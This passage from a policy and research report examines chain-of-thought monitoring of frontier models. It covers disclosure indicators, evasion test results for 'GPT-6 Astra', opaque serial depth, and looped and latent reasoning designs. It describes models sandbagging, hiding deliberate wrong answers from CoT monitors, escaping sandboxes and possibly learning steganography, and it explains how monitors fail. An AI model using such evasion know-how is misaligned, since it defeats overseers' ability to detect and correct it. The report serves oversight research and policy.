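| Controllability | GPT-6 Astra far above GPT-5.6 Sol at equal CoT length | Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly above Claude Mythos Preview, with the best-performing prompt | Gemini 4 Argon no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal CoT length |
| Faithfulness | Its own tests of CoT faithfulness | A score for "unfaithful thinking" from an automated audit | No systematic results in its safety reports |
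| Detection | Its own standard tests, plus evasion tests | Several adversarial datasets, plus stealth tests in SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | LinuxArena, an internal codebase and honeypots |
| Uplift | CoT-only, action-only and full-context monitors | Monitors with and without access to the reasoning, in SHADE-Arena | CoT-only, action-only and combined monitors |

SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena are test environments in which an AI agent tries to carry out sabotage or another harmful task alongside its normal work.

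Readers can't use these results to rank the three companies' models. For controllability, each company compares its new model with one of its own older models, which doesn't show whether Argon is easier to monitor than Mythos 5.1. Even for Astra alone, UK AISI's controllability score is more than 30 percentage points above the one OpenAI highlights.

### Five conditions and five indicators

Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, who wrote *Transparency Disclosures*, want developers to report a common set of indicators. They first circulated the proposal in July 2026, in a version by Davies and Oliver Guest, and updated it in the autumn after the Astra results. They treat CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions and choose an indicator for each:

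| Condition | An example of how it fails | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in its internal states | Third-party access and architecture details | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| It is in readable human language | The text drifts into shorthand that only the model uses | Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, by type of task |
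| It is faithful | The model invents reasons for an answer it has already chosen | Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after post-training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor accepts a bad excuse | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system |
| The chain of thought improves on action-only monitoring | A monitor does equally well without it | Uplift | Results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors |

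If an early condition fails, the later ones hardly matter. So when several indicators get worse at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Davies and Bearman don't claim the five conditions are exhaustive, but every failure they found in the research literature breaks at least one.

Access comes first partly because outsiders need the raw chain of thought to check the other indicators. Summaries are a poor substitute. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it couldn't compare how often Astra and Sol mentioned being tested, and compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

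The naturalness score would come from a language model that researchers have calibrated against human ratings. The score should cover long sessions as well as single questions. UK AISI measured Astra's legibility in a single turn but has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible later in a session. An average over short tasks would not show this change.

Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways:

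- A cue-based test checks whether the model mentions a hint that changed its answer. If it doesn't, the stated reasoning is probably a rationalisation.
- A perturbation test changes or removes part of the chain of thought and checks whether performance falls as expected. It looks for cases where the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, although the words don't describe that computation.
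- A paraphrasing test rewords the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording was probably carrying hidden information.

Running these tests before and after post-training would show whether the training made the chain of thought less faithful.

System cards should also report uplift separately for each kind of harm. Suppose access to the chain of thought raises the catch rate for sabotage from 95% to 97%, and for deliberate underperformance from 5% to 65%. The uplifts are 2 and 60 points, so the average of 31 describes neither well. Uplift can also fall either because the chain of thought has become less informative or because action-only monitoring has improved, and both seem to have happened with Astra. Developers therefore need to publish the scores with and without the chain of thought, as well as the difference.

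Davies and Bearman's chain covers need, readability and detection, but it has no condition for what happens after the monitor raises a flag. It also has none for whether the tests were as hard as deployment, although Davies and Bearman do ask developers to report differences between the tested and deployed monitors. Excellent results on all five indicators would therefore support only part of a safety case.

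### How the indicators were chosen

Davies and Bearman started with 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on five questions:

- How much would it reveal about monitorability?
- Does a validated way to measure it exist?
- Could an outsider verify it without trusting the developer?
- How easily could the developer collect it?
- Would the developer realistically agree to publish it?

The maximum total is therefore 25. They compared candidates only within each condition, so some rejected candidates scored higher than some chosen for other conditions.

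| Candidate | Informativeness | External verifiability | Total | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to the chain of thought | 5 | 5 | 22 | Yes |
| Paraphrasing tests | 5 | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Monitor detection rate | 5 | 3 | 19 | Yes |
| Legibility | 5 | 4 | 18 | Yes |
| Coverage and length of the chain of thought | 3 | 4 | 18 | No |
| Real incidents that bypassed the monitor | 5 | 3 | 18 | No |
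| Architecture details | 4 | 3 | 17 | Yes |
| Uplift | 5 | 2 | 16 | Yes |
| Optimisation pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | 12 | No |

Davies and Bearman admit the method is rough. They defined only the scores of 1 and 5, so the scores in between depend on their judgement. One author of the original paper assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the top candidates. Nobody scored the list independently, so they describe the precise rankings as indicative.

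Two of the omissions are questionable. One is real incidents, which scored only one point lower than the detection rate. Davies and Bearman call such incidents the most direct evidence of failure and point out that aviation and nuclear power already have similar incident reporting. A developer can report both its monitor's test results and the cases that the monitor missed in practice.

Optimisation pressure on the chain of thought scored badly because outsiders can't verify it and developers guard their training methods. But it is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, and the proposal already recommends embedding evaluators inside companies. An evaluator with access to the training records could check for this pressure, as Apollo plans to do when it assesses whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive for subversion.

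### The audit of three developers

Davies and Bearman checked the latest system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with research the companies had published over the past year. They rated each company as fully disclosing uplift and only partially disclosing the other four indicators. A partial rating typically means that the company tested a single domain, reported the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary without the raw data.

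For four of the five indicators, the audit shows only that companies can report part of what Davies and Bearman recommend, because no company has yet made the full disclosure. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the full set is feasible, which they base on at least one company having reported every indicator.

Companies with identical marks also differ in what they report. Google DeepMind gets a partial mark for both legibility and faithfulness, although it reports legibility in line with the proposed scale and has no systematic faithfulness results in its safety reports. Anthropic's full mark for uplift looks generous, because the proposed test uses three kinds of monitor across standard threat scenarios, while the paper describes Anthropic's test as a comparison with and without reasoning on a single evaluation. Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators or an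 independent verification organisation repeat the audit with deeper access.

### Shared tests and code

Developers could also make their results more comparable by running the same tests. OpenAI's April 2026 release includes most of the datasets from its monitorability suite and the code for calculating g-mean². It leaves out some tests that use private or restricted data, and its program for running evaluations is only an example that uses simulated model and monitor outputs. Even with the open code, outsiders need a model's raw chain of thought to repeat a developer's results.

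The release also includes a correction to the method, which shows how a card could report a decline that never happened. In an intervention test, researchers run a problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is the rate of the hinted behaviour with the hint minus the rate without it. OpenAI originally kept every problem where this estimate was positive. But even if a hint does nothing, chance alone will make the estimate positive about half the time. The monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

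Guan and colleagues now split the runs, using 60% to decide whether to keep the problem and the other 40% to score the monitor. They keep a problem only if the effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error. With 18 runs in each condition, a rise from 3 cases to 6 is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the problem is dropped. A rise from 3 to 10 is about 2.7 standard errors, so it stays. If the same runs were used for both steps, a problem that passed the filter by luck would also be scored on those lucky runs.

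In one OpenAI training run, monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall late in training. Under the new method, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score. Guan and colleagues concluded that the apparent fall was noise, not hidden sandbagging.

However, the filter can also remove problems where the hint has a real but small effect. If a hint raises the rate of some behaviour from 20% to 30%, for example, the problem would pass only about one time in ten with 18 runs in each condition. The corrected score is therefore weak evidence about subtle influences, such as a slight bias in a model's judgement. A card should state how many problems the filter removed.

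Each company also designs its own tests, a problem that outside testing avoids. Davies and Bearman point to METR's SHUSHCAST framework as an independent benchmark. METR's January 2026 tests of hidden side tasks already covered models from more than one company, but METR may have seen only summaries of Claude's reasoning. For METR's later assessment of risks inside four companies, the developers gave it raw chains of thought under agreed terms. If METR ran the same side tasks with that access, it could produce the cross-company comparison that system cards lack.

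### What an evasion result has to state

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret an evasion result. The Astra card is a good one to check against this list because it has the most detailed published evasion tests:

| Information | Why it matters | What the Astra card provides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A later version may be better at hiding | Results for the named model, although Apollo tested a near-final version |
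| Instructed or trained evasion | They measure different things | Instructions, plus one condition that only mentions the monitor |
| Effort spent on elicitation | A weak attempt understates ability | Several kinds of prompt, and step-by-step guidance in some tests |
| Task difficulty | Long reasoning is harder to hide | Results at several levels of reasoning effort, and the length of reasoning that the maths problems need |
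| The monitor and its inputs | A CoT-only monitor may fail where a full-context one succeeds | What each monitor could read, and whether it was specialised or part of the production system |
| False alarm rate | A monitor that flags everything never misses | Catch rates, but no false alarm rate in the text on the evasion tests |
| Number of trials | A few trials can't rule out a substantial miss rate | Numbers of tasks or questions for several tests |
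| Differences from deployment | The deployed monitor may do better or worse | Separate results for parts of the production system in some tests |

By this list, the card strongly supports the conclusion that Astra can hide deliberate wrong answers from a CoT monitor when told to. The test on dangerous knowledge used 400 questions with three answers to each. Astra's accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, or about 64 questions. Even if the catch rate of under 11% is based on only 64 independent cases, its 95% confidence interval reaches no higher than about 21%. Some of the wrong answers could have been honest mistakes, which no monitor should flag, but these probably explain little of Astra's result because a monitor caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers on the same test.

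Readers can't make such a comparison with Sol for software engineering from the card. Sol didn't underperform on that test even when OpenAI asked it to, so the monitor had no underperformance to detect.

The evidence that a full-context monitor catches sandbox escapes is weaker than "no successful evasions" suggests. OpenAI used 40 coding tasks and 10 kinds of vulnerable sandbox. If each task counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the evasion rate is about 7%. If success depends mainly on the kind of sandbox, there are only 10 independent attempts and the bound is about 26%. Both figures assume that Astra escaped every time, and they would be higher if it didn't. For its sabotage test, OpenAI built a specialised monitor for high recall "with little concern for low precision", so near-zero evasion in that test doesn't mean that staff could use it on ordinary traffic.

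The card can't show the most that Astra could hide, because OpenAI prompted the model to evade monitoring but didn't train it to. It also can't show that Astra is harder to monitor than Mythos 5.1 or Argon, or that OpenAI's deployed monitoring is adequate. UK AISI sets a good example in its part of the card. It reports that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but states that it didn't test evasion directly and makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

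### Objections to fuller reporting

Developers could train or tune their models to do well on whatever they have to report. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by specifying what to disclose and letting the developer choose the test. They also argue that several indicators together are harder to game, because a model with excellent faithfulness scores that often evades its monitor would look suspicious. The second argument is better, because a developer that can choose its own test can choose one that flatters its model, and results from different tests would still not be comparable, which is the problem the proposal is supposed to fix. It would be better to combine a public test that everyone runs with a private one that outside evaluators change regularly. Developers could still train on the public test, but a large gap between the two scores would reveal that they had.

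Developers have good commercial and safety reasons to keep some information out of a public card. Rivals can use raw chains of thought to train their own models, the text sometimes contains dangerous information, and architecture details are commercially valuable. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to this information to qualified third parties. Google DeepMind has said that it may share raw reasoning for a specific assurance purpose. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to share architecture information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks.

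Secrecy is a much weaker reason to leave out the information listed above, because a rival would gain almost nothing from knowing the number of trials or the false alarm rate. But if developers published a production monitor's exact prompt and alarm threshold, a future model could learn about them from its training data. Developers should give those details to outside evaluators and publish only the resulting rates.

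The objection that disclosure changes nothing is harder to answer. Davies and Bearman accept that a developer could report worse scores every year without acting on them. They expect publicity to help, and the Astra card did attract attention, including from US senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed OpenAI for a risk assessment. But they acknowledge that OpenAI released the model anyway, so reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Under voluntary reporting, a company that runs hard evasion tests and publishes the results can also look worse than one that doesn't run them, which is a good argument for requiring the same tests of every developer.

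Reporting would have more effect if developers said in advance what result would change their plans. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. This is stronger than a promise to publish scores, but the card doesn't give the limit. *Transparency Disclosures* also describes a September proposal by Shah and Dragan, published by the DeepMind Institute, that would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does.

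Regulators may eventually require more than companies volunteer. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Office is already designated to receive reports on monitorability. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers model reporting and the risk of losing control of AI systems, among other subjects. A filing to a regulator could include architecture details and monitor settings that don't belong in a public card. The AI Office should also ask for evasion results, with the number of trials and the false alarm rate for each.

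## Do the results hold if models reason without writing it down?

The results hold only to the extent that a model still has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all the evasion results so far come from models that did their long reasoning in text. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in their internal states instead, and in September 2026 the press reported that GPT-6 Astra was a small step in that direction.

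### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer can carry a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a frontier model probably has around 100 layers. A chain of reasoning steps that each depend on the last can therefore run through only about 100 layers before the model has to write something down, however much text it has read.

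To solve a problem that takes 250 such steps, the model must therefore write down at least two intermediate results. The explainer *Opaque serial depth* cites Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who calls today's transformers wide but shallow because they do a lot of work in parallel but few steps in sequence.

The top layer can also send only a little information back to the bottom layer with each token, because choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A model that could send back an internal state of 5,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, would convey up to 80,000 bits, but nobody can yet read those numbers the way a person reads a sentence.

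### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token.

Counting layers would be the obvious way to measure this, but it isn't clear what counts as one layer, or whether a complicated layer should count for more than a simple one. They count elementary operations instead. They treat a model as a circuit in which each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms a single number. If a model with S parameters computes the function f, then

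Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in S. In words, take the longest path through each circuit, then choose the circuit whose longest path is shortest. The limit on size rules out a gigantic lookup table, which could store every answer in advance and so make any computation look shallow.

The next step is to mark some points in the computation as interpretable, including the inputs and outputs. For each such point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes it from the interpretable points before it. Then

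opaque serial depth = max over interpretable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function. That takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them up in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). That takes 4.
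- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which takes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These figures are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable.

Longer inputs add very little. For the largest Gemma 3 model the formula is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the second term comes to 20 × 17 = 340, and doubling the length would add only another 20. The design of the model matters far more. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the internal state:

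| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons for K steps in its internal states | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The memory puts no limit on how long a model can reason, because the model can read from it, compute further and write the result back any number of times. An agent with such a memory could continue a line of reasoning over weeks of work without ever putting it into words.

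A low depth limits how long an unwritten computation can be, but it doesn't reveal what the computation is about, so a model with low depth can still be hard to monitor. A few thousand operations in sequence, with a vast number in parallel at each step, may be enough for a model to decide to put less effort into a task.

### What counts as interpretable

The measure depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no precise definition of "interpretable". *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this choice can change the result. DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. If its intermediate drafts are interpretable, its depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, its depth is roughly 48 times as large, because 48 steps then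 count as one hidden computation.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to reduce the room for argument by asking where the tokens came from instead of how readable they are. A point in the computation counts as interpretable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
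- Nobody has since added new kinds of output that have no such origin.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

A developer can work out the depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings. That's much cheaper than discovering after training that nobody can monitor the model.

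Ordinary post-training doesn't change the depth. A developer could use reinforcement learning to penalise long or suspicious reasoning until the text became useless to a monitor, and the depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using the measure alongside tests of monitorability. An unchanged depth therefore doesn't justify continuing to rely on an old evasion result.

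### Loops and internal feedback

One way to give a model more unwritten reasoning is to run some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Researchers call this a looped transformer or recurrent depth. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model of this kind that did much better on reasoning tasks when it used more computation, without writing any more text. Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they trained only one model at scale.

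*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) presents a looped model whose users can increase the number of loops after training, without adding parameters or making the text longer. In a safety case, an evasion test run with four loops is therefore weak evidence about the same model running with 32.

The other way is to reason without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) feed the model's last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Their method, Coconut, beat written reasoning on certain logic tasks that require a lot of searching. One internal state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to a single line of thought. A person who tried to translate those states into English might not find one argument to follow.

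A simplified example, which counts layers instead of elementary operations, shows how differently the two designs behave. Start with a model of 100 layers:

| What the model does | Calculation | Longest unwritten chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs each layer once per token | 100 | 100 |
| Runs 60 of the layers four times | 40 + 60 × 4 | 280 |
| Runs 60 of the layers 32 times | 40 + 60 × 32 | 1,960 |
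| Feeds its internal state back for 1,000 steps | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 100 between one token and the next | 100 |

The model that writes 1,000 tokens can do as long a calculation as the one that uses internal feedback, about 100,000 layers in total. But it has to write a token every 100 layers, and a monitor can read those tokens.

### Which premises fail

The premises of the monitoring argument (need, readability, detection, response and test difficulty) fare very differently under the two designs:

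| Premise | A model with limited looping | A model that reasons entirely in internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Weaker, because the model can do more before it writes | Fails |
| Readability | Uncertain until someone tests it again | Fails, because there is no text |
| Detection | A CoT monitor may still work, at a different rate | Fails for a CoT monitor, though a monitor of actions or internal states may work |
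| Response | Much as before, if warnings come as early | Harder, because the first warning may be the harmful act itself |
| Test difficulty | Old tests may be too easy | Old tests don't apply |

The chain of thought could still be quite useful if looping is limited. The maths problems that OpenAI asked Astra to solve secretly take it at least 1,000 tokens, which in the simplified model allows a chain of up to 100,000 layers. Going from 100 unwritten layers to 280 wouldn't be enough to solve such a problem, so Astra would still have to write a lot, and a monitor could still catch it. The danger is with shorter reasoning, because the same increase would let a model work out a 250-layer plan that it previously had to write down in part. Nobody can say in advance how many harmful plans are of that size, so the old results need retesting.

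For a fully latent reasoner, Schulz's safety case fails at its opening claim, since the model keeps all its capabilities without a chain of thought. An evasion test would still produce numbers, but they would be meaningless. A CoT-only monitor would miss everything. A full-context monitor might do well, but only because it sees the actions, so the chain of thought would provide no uplift. The developer could ask the model to explain what it had done, but even a legible explanation could be false, because the model wouldn't have needed it to do the work.

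Monitors could read something other than text, such as a model's internal states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a point in a computation is interpretable if people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Some monitorability tests already have roughly this form, because they check whether a monitor can detect that a hint changed the answer or that a program cheats. In principle, testers could run them with a monitor that reads internal states. If it did as well as today's CoT monitors, the loss of text would matter much less. OpenAI already uses classifiers on internal activity to flag sessions for closer checking, but flagging a suspicious session is much easier than working out what the model is planning.

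### The dispute over Astra's design

Astra is the first frontier model to make these questions urgent, but little public evidence exists about how it works. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used looping for part of the model, and that the method can make a model considerably cheaper to run. His article follows up the report in The Information that started the dispute. He writes that several OpenAI researchers criticised that report and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

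That comes close to confirming that Astra loops, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which covers developments through October, notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. It adds that no frontier model is known for certain to use fully latent reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. His doubt is reasonable, because a loop adds unwritten computation before each token but doesn't remove any text. Whether the model then writes less depends on its training.

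OpenAI's most specific statement comes from Pachocki, who said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If, for illustration, GPT-4 and Astra both had 100 different layers, Astra could run at most 200 layers in total. It could then run 60 of its layers twice (40 + 120 = 160) but not three times (40 + 180 = 220). If true, the statement allows modest looping but rules out the four loops in the example above and anything like 1,000 steps of internal feedback.

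Most of the critics worried less about Astra itself than about what comes next. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could increase the looping until nobody could monitor the chain of thought at all. Greenblatt mainly feared that developers would scale the approach until nearly all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Mynet also repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. Experts who spoke to Kahn feared that OpenAI would make looping normal and that other companies would take it further.

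Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". That's too strong, because the closest thing to a red line was the Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer designs that need a chain of thought, which applies only when all else is equal. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made the better point that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to piece together the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that loses readable reasoning can no longer use it to investigate incidents or to prevent them.

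Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about CoT monitoring and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He also said that monitoring might well get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, critics who concentrate on looping are focusing on the wrong cause. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees in part. It attributes some of Astra's decline in monitorability to greater capability and the rest to other causes, and it suggests several possible ones.

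The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much looping contributed to the decline. The cleanest test would be to train two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, and compare how often monitors catch them at equal capability. OpenAI is in a much better position to run this test than anyone else.

### What makes unwritten reasoning better

OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, comes closest to an answer so far. It found that better pretraining improves unwritten reasoning, which supports Pachocki's reply, and that some architecture changes also improve it, which supports his critics. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data matter mainly because they can increase a model's control over its text.

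The effect of pretraining is consistent with Sheffield and colleagues' measurements of open-weight models, whose depth has grown only slowly in recent years. Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and better training lets the model do more within that limit.

OpenAI cautions that no-CoT capability and controllability are both proxies for monitorability. A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may write it out anyway. A monitor may also catch a model that can reshape its text, as one did with most of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. The study therefore gives developers good reasons to retest after certain kinds of change, but it doesn't predict the new evasion rate.

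### Two proposals on architecture

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) came out on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, Westover and Lukas Finnveden, describe it as theirs. It asks AI companies to do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, after outsiders have verified the figures.
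- Share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts review it and run their own experiments.
- Publish a policy that identifies worrying designs, states what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and explains how the company weighs monitorability against performance.

Internal prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design much more easily before it has built a product on it. A company could report depth without revealing its architecture to the public by giving it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, for example "three times as deep as Gemma 3".

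Redwood suggests that outsiders could verify the figures by interviewing employees, as long as employees also had a way to report false claims. This would probably catch a deliberate lie about something as basic as looping, because many engineers would know about it. It's weaker against honest mistakes. Interviews would presumably have missed OpenAI's accidental grading of the chain of thought, because the staff didn't know it was happening.

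Shah and Dragan's proposal, "The case for reasoning transparency", is stricter than Redwood's because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company would need convincing evidence that monitorability hadn't fallen before it adopted a latent design, whereas Redwood's plan lets it adopt the design and disclose the consequences. Shah and Dragan's plan also depends more on having a good test, because a company could otherwise meet the standard with an easy one.

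| | Redwood Research | Shah and Dragan |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer has to do | Disclose depth, evidence and a policy | Show that monitorability hasn't fallen |
| If the evidence is unclear | The developer can go ahead, and outsiders know about it | The developer hasn't met the standard |
| What it needs most | Reliable outside verification | A monitorability test that works without text |

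Rules of this kind could make models less capable. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece, argues that models which disclose less of their reasoning can be more powerful and cheaper to run, which gives companies a commercial advantage. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* suggests one reason they can be cheaper, which is that written reasoning takes up more and more of the text a model has to process, while looping takes up none. A company that gave up this advantage while its rivals kept it could lose customers, and the models that are easiest to monitor would then be used less.

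This objection has some force against a ban on latent reasoning, but little against disclosure, because reporting a model's depth takes almost no effort. Even a ceiling on depth might not hold companies back much at the moment. If Pachocki's figure is right, OpenAI built the strongest model of September without going much deeper than GPT-4, so a ceiling at three times GPT-4's depth wouldn't have stopped it. The ceiling would hold companies back later if much deeper designs turned out to be much better. But that is also when the loss of monitorability would be greatest, and it would be useful to have the rule in place before companies stand to make billions of dollars by breaking it.

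A limit on depth would do nothing about a model like Astra, which got much better at evading CoT monitors while, by OpenAI's account, staying fairly shallow. Some people therefore prefer a commitment based on measured monitorability. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant replies that tests alone will overestimate safety, and asks why a commitment couldn't cover both. It should, because a limit on depth also applies to tasks that testers don't think of, and tests can detect a decline in monitorability even when depth hasn't changed.

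### When to retest

Redwood wants outside reviews about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture or training method makes a model significantly deeper. For evasion results, that list of triggers is too short. Any of the following changes should void an earlier result, in the sense that a safety case can no longer cite it until someone has repeated the relevant tests:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test again |
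|---|---|---|
| The model repeats layers, or repeats them more often than in the test | It can complete longer plans before it writes | What it can do without writing, then evasion |
| The model feeds internal states forward in place of tokens | The monitor has little or nothing to read | Everything, with a monitor that reads something else |
| The model gains a memory of internal states, or agents share such states | Plans can pass between sessions or agents without text | Monitoring across whole groups of sessions and agents |
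| The developer trains a new base model | Unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining | What it can do without writing, then evasion |
| The developer does more reinforcement learning, or trains on model-generated data | The model may control its text better | Readability and evasion |
| The developer trains the model on the outputs of a latent reasoner | It may pick up skills it couldn't have learned alone | Evasion, including tests for hidden meanings |
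| The developer changes the monitor or gives it less to read | The catch rate may change | Detection |

Training on another model's outputs is easy to overlook because the new model's own architecture looks harmless. Sheffield and colleagues are particularly concerned that a shallow model might learn steganography from a deeper one, and want companies to disclose when they train models this way.

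A change of monitor is the easiest to deal with, because the developer can run the new monitor over transcripts it already has. If the new monitor flags the old attempts, that's decent evidence that it works. It isn't enough if the model knew about the old monitor and tailored its text to it, because the model might have written something different for the new one.

The depth measure is least complete for agents that share internal states. Redwood points out that these agents could exchange a worrying amount of information while barely lengthening the longest path. A developer could truthfully report a low depth for such a system even though its monitors would miss most of the information the agents exchanged.

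These triggers apply mainly to reassuring results. If a model has already evaded its monitor, more room for unwritten reasoning is unlikely to make its successor easier to monitor. The developer should assume that the successor can evade the monitor too, until a new test or a better monitor shows otherwise.

Developers update their models often, and repeating every test after each small round of training would be expensive. For minor updates, a spot check on a fixed set of tasks is a reasonable compromise, as long as the set is large enough. Suppose a monitor used to catch 95% of attempts and now catches 85%. In 20 attempts, the expected number of misses rises from one to three, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 140 independent tasks for each version. A new base model or architecture calls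 for the full set of tests, because a fixed set of old tasks can't reveal what the model can newly do without writing out its reasoning.
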